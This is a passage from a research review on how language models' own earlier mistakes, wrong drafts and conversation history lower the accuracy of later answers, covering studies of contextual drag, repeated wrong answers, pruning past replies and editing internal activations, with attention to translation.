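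Serval's results qualify the self-conditioning finding without contradicting it. They show that errors can become more common late in a task for other reasons, and that a model can still perform a very simple operation correctly after hundreds of turns. But Serval did not vary the share of wrong answers in the history, so the ledger does not repeat the planted-error test.

The counter also went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines when a block of irrelevant text preceded each record. Serval then tested, in runs of 200 steps, whether a reminder of the last correct count would help.

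| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Answers with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block, with one reminder after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Irrelevant block and a reminder every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |

A single reminder often failed. In 5 of the 15 runs that received one, the counter never returned to the right value, and in 4 others it recovered for a while and then went wrong again. The reminder that worked was repeated before every record, and it was always correct because the experimenter's program supplied it. A translation system could repeat a short list of agreed terms before each passage. But if the list came from the model's own translations, as Loong's name records do, the system would repeat any wrong entries too.

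### From sums to sentences

The original input stays available in both tasks, but using it takes much more work in the running sum. To avoid relying on its last total, the model would have to add up every number since the start. A translation model can get most of what it needs from the current source sentence, so its earlier mistakes should matter less, except where it has to match its own earlier wording.

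The planted-error test is also harder to run on translation, because a sentence has many right translations and someone has to decide what counts as an error. With running totals, the researchers could make exactly half of the history wrong and score the next answer without any judgement.

Self-conditioning seems most likely to carry over when the mistakes share an obvious pattern, as Llama 2's wrong-language sentences did. Scattered small errors give a model less to copy. Mohammed and Niculae lowered pronoun accuracy by planting wrong nouns. That drop is closer to Serval's counter, because the pronoun depended on the noun they had changed.

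A test for self-conditioning in translation would plant errors only in sentences that share no names, terms or pronouns with the next one. If the next translation still got worse as the error rate rose, the cause could not be the model staying consistent with an earlier wrong word. Results at the lowest error rates would matter most in practice, because a good system seldom gets half of its sentences wrong.

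## Failed solutions in the context of reasoning models

In the running-sum test, wrong answers from earlier turns did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 and other reasoning models a harder situation, with a failed attempt at the same problem in the context. Accuracy often fell by 20 points or more, an effect they call contextual drag. The effect matters in practice because many systems use a model to improve on an earlier attempt, its own or another model's.

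### A wrong draft to check

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on eight sets of problems. Four sets came from the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT, two were multiple-choice tests (GPQA in science and MMLU-Redux in general knowledge), one was about computer code, and the last was a number puzzle, the Game of 24. They prepared each set in three steps:

1. Open models solved every problem without help, and the three best became the source of drafts.
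2. The researchers kept only problems for which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. For AIME 2024, this left 10 problems out of 30.
3. Each model then solved the remaining problems 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two.

When there was a draft, the prompt told the model to check it step by step, stop at the first fatal error and judge the draft correct or incorrect. The model then had to write a full solution and could reuse any sound ideas.

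The results therefore apply to fairly hard problems. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 72.7% of all the AIME 2024 problems without a draft but only 51.9% of the selected ones. Most of the models also worked from drafts written by other models, which on AIME 2024 were Qwen3-32B and two of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models. The proprietary models were tested only on the competition problems because of the cost.

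| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | One wrong | Two wrong | Game of 24: no draft | One wrong | Two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
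| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |

GPT-5's loss with one draft amounts to one extra wrong answer in 160, but it fell further on HMMT 2025, from 91.1% to 84.8%. The Gemini results may contain a copying error, because the paper lists identical scores for the two Gemini models in all three conditions on AIME 2025. GPT-OSS-20B lost between 19 and 38 points on each of the eight sets. A few weak models improved slightly on HMMT 2024, where they solved so little alone that their scores had little room to fall.

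Some of the damage depends on the prompt's instructions, which partly explain the lowest GPT-OSS-20B scores. With one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 41.3% when the prompt left out the checking step, which removed about 70% of its loss. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 43.8% to 57.5%. Leaving out the step made little difference to the Nemotron and Qwen3 models on AIME 2024, and they did worse without it on GPQA.

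### How new answers resemble the draft

In the Game of 24, a player combines four whole numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number once. Any answer can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into another, where each change adds, removes or relabels one node.

In an invented example, the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2).

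| Answer | Value | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), the draft | 25 | 0 |
| (6 × 4) − (3 − 2) | 23 | 1 |
| (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) | 24 | 1 |
| (3 × 4) + (2 × 6) | 24 | 4 |

The second and third answers each change one operation. The last answer needs four relabellings: 6 to 3, the minus sign to a multiplication sign, 3 to 2, and 2 to 6. One of the two close answers is right, so a small distance doesn't mean that an answer is wrong.

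Cheng and colleagues measured how close answers were to each wrong draft, with and without that draft in the context. In every model family, answers written with the draft were closer to it on average. This was still true after they removed the prompt's invitation to reuse sound ideas.

Two different behaviours could produce the same average, however. A model might borrow some structure from the draft in most of its answers, or it might sometimes accept the draft as correct and copy it whole, giving a distance of 0. The researchers also separately analysed the answers in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. Those answers were generally closer to the draft too, so copying drafts that the model mistook for correct can't be the whole explanation.

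### When the model knows the draft is wrong

If models merely failed to notice that a draft was wrong, telling them should solve the problem. In one test, the prompt stated several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and warned against copying it. Another analysis kept only the runs in which the model had itself judged an unlabelled draft incorrect. These are the AIME 2024 results with one wrong draft.

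| Model | No draft | Unlabelled | Labelled wrong | Model detected the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 54.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |

On competition mathematics, the label improved the Nemotron and Qwen3 models' scores, but not to the level they reached without a draft. It did not help GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B much worse. In the Game of 24, the label raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to the 78.3% it reached without a draft. Failure to recognize the error therefore seems to explain most of GPT-OSS-20B's loss on the puzzle, but not on competition mathematics.

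On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models tested scored higher with a draft correctly labelled as wrong than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that this benchmark depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. The multiple-choice format may also help, because ruling out one option makes guessing easier.

The last column is biased upwards, as the researchers acknowledge, because it includes only runs in which the model checked the draft successfully. This makes the Nemotron gains hard to interpret. It also makes the GPT-OSS-20B result more striking, since the model scored only 28.5% even in these favourable runs.

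### Cleaning the context or starting afresh

The researchers tried two ways of cleaning a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft, then solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the second, called filtering, the model wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, picked the draft's correct steps that fitted the plan, then solved the problem with only those steps.

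On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 22.7% with an uncleaned wrong draft, 27.0% after revision and 58.4% after filtering. None of the prompts asked for a check. The researchers suggest that the wrong draft also influences the model during revision, whereas the filtering method's plan comes from a fresh start.

Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% without any draft, so filtering gained less than a percentage point over solving from scratch. Across the six models and eight sets of problems, filtering beat solving from scratch in 19 of 48 cases. Filtering also takes three passes instead of one, so discarding the draft would usually have been better.

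Errors inside a single chain of reasoning seem to work similarly. *FoE* (2026) reports that when researchers corrected a later error but not the earlier one that caused it, new errors readily arose from the same source. Correcting the earlier error greatly reduced them.

Cheng and colleagues also retrained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when a draft is wrong. They built 40,000 training examples with wrong drafts. Each combined a check that found the draft incorrect with a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. Another 40,000 examples had correct drafts and taught the model to confirm and reuse their answers.

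| Draft in the context | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 51.9 | 51.9 | 40.2 | 58.6 |
| Wrong, original model | 17.5 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Wrong, retrained model | 40.6 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Correct, original model | 73.1 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| Correct, retrained model | 50.6 | 49.0 | 44.9 | 49.1 |

Retraining helped a lot on AIME 2024 and only a little elsewhere. It also lowered the model's score by 22 to 28 points when the draft was correct, even though half of the examples had taught it to reuse correct drafts. Scheduled sampling had a similar side effect in translation.

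Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer, raised scores by 2 to 5 points when the model had a wrong draft in its context.

### Repeated refinement and independent votes

In iterative refinement, a model solves a problem, then repeatedly reads its latest solution, which may be right or wrong, and writes a new one. Cheng and colleagues ran 16 such chains with GPT-OSS-20B, and its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead took the most common answer from independent attempts, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

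The AIME 2024 scores suggest why refinement fails. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer 73.1% of the time after a correct draft and 17.5% of the time after a wrong one. If c is the share of correct solutions in one round, the share in the next is roughly

0.731c + 0.175(1 − c)

Accuracy starts at 51.9%. In the second round, the model corrects about 8 wrong solutions in every 100 problems but spoils about 14 right ones, so accuracy falls to 46.4%. It then falls to 43.3% and eventually settles at 39.4%. With the retrained model's scores, it settles at 45.1%, which is better but still below a single attempt by the original model. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard and assumes that the model's own drafts affect it as other models' drafts do.

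Refinement can work when it fixes more mistakes than it introduces. It raised quality scores in most of the translation experiments, perhaps because most of a draft translation is already usable.

Voting has a different weakness because it selects the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If the right answer appears in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 20%, a large vote will nearly always select the right one. But if a wrong answer is the most common, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to select it.

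The attempts also have to be independent. With one wrong draft in the context, the chance that at least one of five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B was right fell from 83.1% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. If all the attempts read the same bad draft, they would therefore be much less likely to include a right answer that voting could select. The same problem may explain why voting barely helped in the running sum.

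### Repeating the same wrong answer

The distance measure in the Game of 24 shows resemblance, while multiple-choice questions allow a simpler check of whether the model picks the same wrong option again. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that do not reason at length before answering. The context was a conversation in which the user had asked the same GPQA question several times and the assistant had always given the same wrong answer. The researchers picked that answer at random from the wrong options and wrote the assistant's replies themselves.

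The table gives the percentage of each model's wrong answers that repeated the planted one.

| Model | After 2 wrong replies | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45 | 94 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70 | 90 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58 | 65 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 | 83 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 80 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 72 | 77 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87 | 90 | 94 |

GPQA questions have three wrong options, so a model that chose evenly among them would match the planted one a third of the time. The result that the paper summarizes as "above 75%" holds for all seven models only after ten repetitions. On six multiple-choice tests, accuracy also fell almost steadily as the number of planted replies rose from one to five.

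Large proprietary models were affected too. On 43 geometry problems, wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37% on average. A wrong answer suggested by the user lowered it by 39%.

Models also copy correct examples. On one programming problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts. After a correct sample program appeared in five earlier turns, it wrote the same program all 50 times. This fits the in-context learning explanation for self-conditioning.

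As a remedy, Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the training prompts and used reinforcement learning to reward a correct final answer. They compared this with the same training without planted errors. The scores below are for GPQA with three wrong replies in the context, after training on easier science questions.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary training | Training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
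| Gemma 2 2B | 3.5 | 4.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.2 | 19.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.2 | 16.2 | 17.7 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so only Gemma did better than chance after the training, and Qwen3's score hardly changed. The gains were more consistent on questions about social situations, where Qwen3 scored 71% on one test, compared with 45% after ordinary training.

If the planted answers in training are always wrong, a model may learn to avoid any answer it has already seen. Testing the trained models with correct answers in the context would show whether this had happened, just as it showed a drawback of retraining GPT-OSS-20B. Nam and colleagues also found that the training did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several live attempts. They point out that a model that has made such mistakes may be unable to solve the problem at all, in which case preserving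 its original ability is not enough.

### Does thinking protect a model or not?

Sinha and colleagues concluded that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning, while Cheng and colleagues found large losses in models that think at length. Both tested Qwen3 with thinking turned on, so their results probably differ because of how the experiments were designed.

| | Running sum | Contextual drag |
|---|---|---|
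| What is wrong in the context | Bare totals from earlier turns | A written solution |
| Its link to the new task | The last total is the starting point for a new addition | It attempts the same problem |
| What the model must do with it | Continue from the last total | Check it, then solve the problem |
| Difficulty | Easy steps | Problems that models often fail |
| What counts as correct | The right change to the last total, even if that total is wrong | The right final answer |

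The last row matters most because a model that reasoned correctly from a wrong earlier result, without correcting it, would pass the running-sum test but would usually fail Cheng and colleagues' test. The running-sum test therefore did not measure whether a thinking model could recover from a wrong result.

The thinking models also didn't need most of their earlier answers to compute the running sum, whereas Cheng and colleagues' prompt made models examine the wrong solution closely.

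Moving the errors into past turns does not guarantee protection either. In Nam and colleagues' geometry test, wrong answers in Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier turns lowered its accuracy even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. Those were answers to the same question it was being asked again, unlike the old totals in the running sum.

How well thinking models recover also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined failures within a model's own reasoning. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models, but they recovered less often on LogiQA2, a test the paper classifies as pattern matching.

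Both findings can therefore be true. Thinking seems to protect a model when the earlier errors have little to do with the next step, but much less when they offer a wrong answer to the current problem. A direct test would be to give the same thinking models wrong solutions to other problems, matched for type and length. If these left accuracy unchanged but a wrong solution to the current problem lowered it, the content of the draft would be the cause. If both lowered accuracy, thinking would protect models less than the running sum suggests, and task difficulty would more likely explain the different results.

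## Removing a model's earlier answers from what it reads

Cheng and colleagues found that discarding a wrong draft usually worked better than trying to clean it. In the running sum, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context held only recent turns. Deciding what to discard is harder in an ordinary conversation, because nobody has marked which replies are wrong and the user may refer back to any of them. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of removing a model's replies from the text of real conversations. Armstrong kept the text and removed an answer's influence from the model's internal state.

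### Tasks revealed piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 600 tasks, such as writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. The models received each task either in one message or split across several. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the melting is mentioned last. A model that answers before then will answer 3 hours, and must then discard that answer to reach the correct one, 5 hours.

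Scores were 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces over several messages. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording accounts for little of the drop. The best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between a model's best and worst runs more than doubled. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Laban and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models answering too early and then relying on those answers.

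In another test, the user restated all the pieces at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9% when it read the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier conversation lowered the average by about 14 points, but some of that drop may be due to its length or the user's scattered messages rather than GPT-4o's own replies.

### Real conversations with less history

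Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used 350 conversations, mostly in English, between people and assistants such as ChatGPT. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered each user message from the second onwards, using the full history and four shorter versions of it. GPT-5 then compared each answer from a shortened history with the full-history answer and picked the better one, or called a tie, on quality and on staying on topic.

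The table shows for how many of the four models the shorter history was comparable to the full one.

| What the model read before the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last user message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
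| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is used loosely here, since it includes cases where the full history won significantly more often, as long as the two confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart. Still, the summaries and the last exchange took up only about an eighth as much context as the full history. Summaries sometimes beat the full history and shortened the models' answers by about a quarter.

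So little was lost partly because many messages don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of user messages after the first as self-contained, such as a request to describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on a reply ("Use Python instead of Java"), which a model can often follow by starting again from the user's earlier messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back without such detail. For example, when a user who has asked for references writes "The second one is not working", the model needs to see the list it gave. On both kinds of follow-up message, answers written without the earlier replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

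These results depend on an AI judge. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions on quality and agreed with 74. The judge read the full history, which might have led it to prefer answers that fitted the earlier replies. When it read only the user's messages, answers written without the earlier replies often did as well as answers written with them.

A bigger problem for studying error propagation is that the main experiment kept the replies from the original conversations, so the tested models were mostly reading other models' mistakes. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model read its own replies. In that version, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B gave better answers when their earlier replies were omitted, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the full history.

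### What carries over from earlier replies

In the paper's leading example, a user asks GPT-5.2 for code that plots a data set with UMAP, a method for showing complex data in two dimensions. The code uses the Jaccard formula to measure the distance between data points. Later the user writes "Use TSNE instead", referring to a similar method. GPT-5.2 keeps the Jaccard setting if its earlier code is in the context, but writes a new program with standard settings if that code is removed.

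The carried-over setting may have been harmless. Huang and colleagues call it a bug because they consider it incompatible with the t-SNE function in scikit-learn, a programming library, but that function accepts the Jaccard distance, which suits the yes/no data in the example. If the judge made the same mistake, its scores of 3 out of 10 with the history and 8 without it exaggerate the damage.

In a clearer example, Qwen3-4B wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, though both have adult narrators. The user then asked for an abstract of a different text, which mentioned neither book. Qwen3-4B listed both again, but not when its earlier reply was hidden.

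To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for problems caused by earlier replies. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39.3% of the conversations had at least one flagged reply. The most common problem was continuing with an earlier task or assumption after the user changed the instructions.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96 flagged replies they retested. They conclude that the content of the replies caused the harm, not the length of the context. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because an answer cannot repeat a mistake from a reply that is no longer in the context. Scoring the new answers for correctness would have better tested whether length also did harm.

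### Blanking replies when answers can be checked

Answers to mathematics problems can be scored without a judge. Huang and colleagues gave the models 103 of Laban and colleagues' mathematics problems piece by piece, and either kept each model's own replies or replaced them with a placeholder. Hiding the replies partly restored accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail in an early reply and then treated it as part of the problem.

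*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the general claim as an inequality. If U stands for the user's messages and A for the model's earlier replies, then on average

P(correct | U, A) < P(correct | U)

The evidence that removing a model's earlier answers helps is mixed. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting earlier replies improved the accuracy of all six models tested on video question answering, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found less consistent results when they tested five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on Laban and colleagues' six tasks. After each conversation, they replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

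The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Splitting the tasks into pieces had lowered these models' scores by about 19 points on average, so blanking the replies recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. Blanking raised scores by 22.3 points on a task of writing commands for software tools, but lowered them by 13.3 points on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code the model could build on. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 14.9 points. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanking turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened even if the model had answered again with its history intact.

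Length does not seem to explain the gain. On a smaller set of conversations, replacing the original reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the reply's word count raised them by 6.8.

### Choosing which replies to remove

Some replies help and others hurt, so it would be better to remove only the harmful ones. Li and colleagues blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done worse than it did with the complete task. On average, 31.5% of the replies in a conversation were harmful, meaning that blanking them improved the final score. Blanking made no difference for 57.6% and lowered the score for 10.8%. A reply's distance from the end was almost unrelated to whether it was harmful, so deleting the oldest replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

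These figures probably overstate the harm, because a model that has failed once may succeed on a second try even if it still reads all its earlier replies. For 40 of the conversations, the researchers also had Qwen3-14B continue from the same point with nothing blanked. Compared with these runs, blanking a reply still gave a score 8.5 points higher on average.

Huang and colleagues' approach is to decide before each answer whether to show the model any of its earlier replies. They trained a classifier on GPT-5.2's results to estimate the probability p that the judge would prefer the full-history answer. It uses the type of message, the length of the history and a numerical representation of the text. The system then computes

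S = p − λ(l / l̄)

where l is the length of the earlier replies, l̄ is the average length and λ sets how much weight to give to cost. It keeps the replies if S reaches a chosen threshold. This preserved more than 99% of the performance with full history while using 87% of the tokens. The classifier predicts the judge's preference rather weakly, with an F1 score of 0.61, and its main benefit is a modest saving in cost. It also removes all the replies or none, so it cannot single out a faulty one.

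Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to find the faulty step itself. Their system, Loci, records how the assistant interpreted each exchange as a rule that excludes some possibilities. If a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m., the rule excludes the flight the user wants. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci estimates a probability b(x) that each remaining candidate x is the right one. The probability that interpretation i was wrong is then

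cᵢ = sum of b(x) over all candidates x that interpretation i excludes

Suppose two evening flights have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and morning flights make up the remaining 0.3. The interpretation "before 6 p.m." excludes both evening flights, so its score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Loci deletes interpretations with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with medium scores, and keeps the rest.

Loci was tested on a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asks yes/no questions to identify an animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, Llama with Loci needed 8.1 more turns on average to find the answer, compared with 41.8 when it started over. Loci needed 46 to 79% fewer turns than the best alternative in each category, which was to check earlier interpretations with the user in a simpler order. It also found errors more efficiently than Llama did when asked to look for its own mistakes.

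Restarting came closer to Loci in a test on booking-style dialogues, taking 3.2 extra turns compared with 2.6 for Loci, because the user could quickly restate a few requirements. Loci also needs a finite list of possible answers and a user who reports that something is wrong, and a translation system normally has neither.

### Removing an answer's influence inside the model

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how one answer affects the next in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study used six yes/no questions on each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and lawyers. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, then asked a different question about the same subject, so the two versions of the conversation differed by a single token.

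The effect is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". If ℓ is the log-odds for the second question, the coupling between the two questions is

κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No")

For example, if the second answer is "Yes" with a probability of 60% after a first "Yes" and 50% after a first "No", the coupling is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 0.41. The coupling is positive when the first answer makes the same answer more likely the second time, and negative when it makes the opposite answer more likely. In 21 of the models, switching the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, it changed by 71 points.

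The experiment measures how much earlier answers influence later ones, whether or not either is wrong. Most of the questions are matters of opinion, and the influence is often reasonable. Someone who has said that most lawyers are honest should be more likely to call them trustworthy, and someone who has called a tomato a fruit may well decline to call it a vegetable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one wrong answer causes another. Armstrong also turned thinking off in the Qwen3 models, so the results don't show whether reasoning would weaken the influence.

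At each layer, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Armstrong subtracted the activations for an inserted "No" from those for an inserted "Yes". The result is a direction, meaning a pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall. The directions for different questions turned out to have a large part in common, even when the questions were about unrelated topics. Averaging them gives a shared direction g. To remove it, Armstrong changed the activations h in a range of layers to

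h − (h·g − m)g

where h·g measures how strongly the pattern is present and m is its average strength in ordinary text. The formula sets the pattern to its usual strength and leaves everything else in the activations unchanged.

Removing the shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left 75% or more. The shared direction therefore accounts for most of the coupling, but models respond to it differently. One version of Qwen3-4B had positive coupling for 12% of question pairs when told to answer as a survey respondent and for 81% when told to be a helpful assistant.

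Removal also affected other abilities. The table shows the five models with the largest increases in perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The last three columns show results for a version that leaves the first token unchanged, because many models attend heavily to that token whatever it is.

| Model | Perplexity, all tokens edited | Perplexity, first token spared | Coupling left | Answers to single questions unchanged |
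|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | × 15.4 | × 1.10 | 0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | × 1.86 | × 1.00 | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | × 1.81 | × 1.00 | 14% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | × 1.44 | × 1.01 | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | × 1.15 | × 1.00 | 7% | 91% |

Leaving the first token unchanged nearly eliminated the increase in perplexity, but Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B still changed more than a third of their answers to questions asked with no earlier answer present. In these models, the direction seems to carry a general tendency to say yes or no as well as information about a previous answer.

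### The cost of deletion in translation

A model's earlier answers may do little harm in translation, so removing them may help little. Laban and colleagues also tested translation, revealing two more sentences of a ten-sentence German document in each turn and asking for an English translation of everything so far. GPT-4o scored 40.9 BLEU this way and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once, while GPT-4o-mini scored 42.1 and 41.7, respectively. The researchers suggest that the models could translate most sentences independently of the others and that BLEU misses problems that span sentences.

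Deleting earlier output would also remove information that the source text doesn't contain. Loong, one of the memory agents, wrote a Chinese name as "Xiao", while the human translation has "Shaw". The Chinese text doesn't show which spelling the model used earlier. If a model without access to its earlier output chose "Xiao" 90% of the time, independently at each mention, it would have a 35% chance of spelling the name consistently over ten mentions. Pronouns have the same problem because they have to match the noun that the model chose earlier.

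Rules designed for conversations could delete text that a translation needs. A request to translate "Captain Xiao opened the door" looks self-contained, so a system that hides earlier replies for such messages would hide the earlier spelling of the name when the model needs it. A one-sentence summary of an earlier passage would probably leave out the gender of a noun. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that keeping the beginning and end of each reply and cutting the middle was a good compromise. In a translation, that would delete any name or noun in the middle.

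Editing the model's internal state has a similar drawback, because an edit that stopped pronouns from depending on earlier German nouns would prevent correct pronouns as well as wrong ones. Armstrong did not test the method on tasks that require consistency between turns, and warns that removing the coupling may be undesirable there. Armstrong's direction separates "Yes" from "No", so there is no reason to expect that removing it would correct a mistranslated noun.
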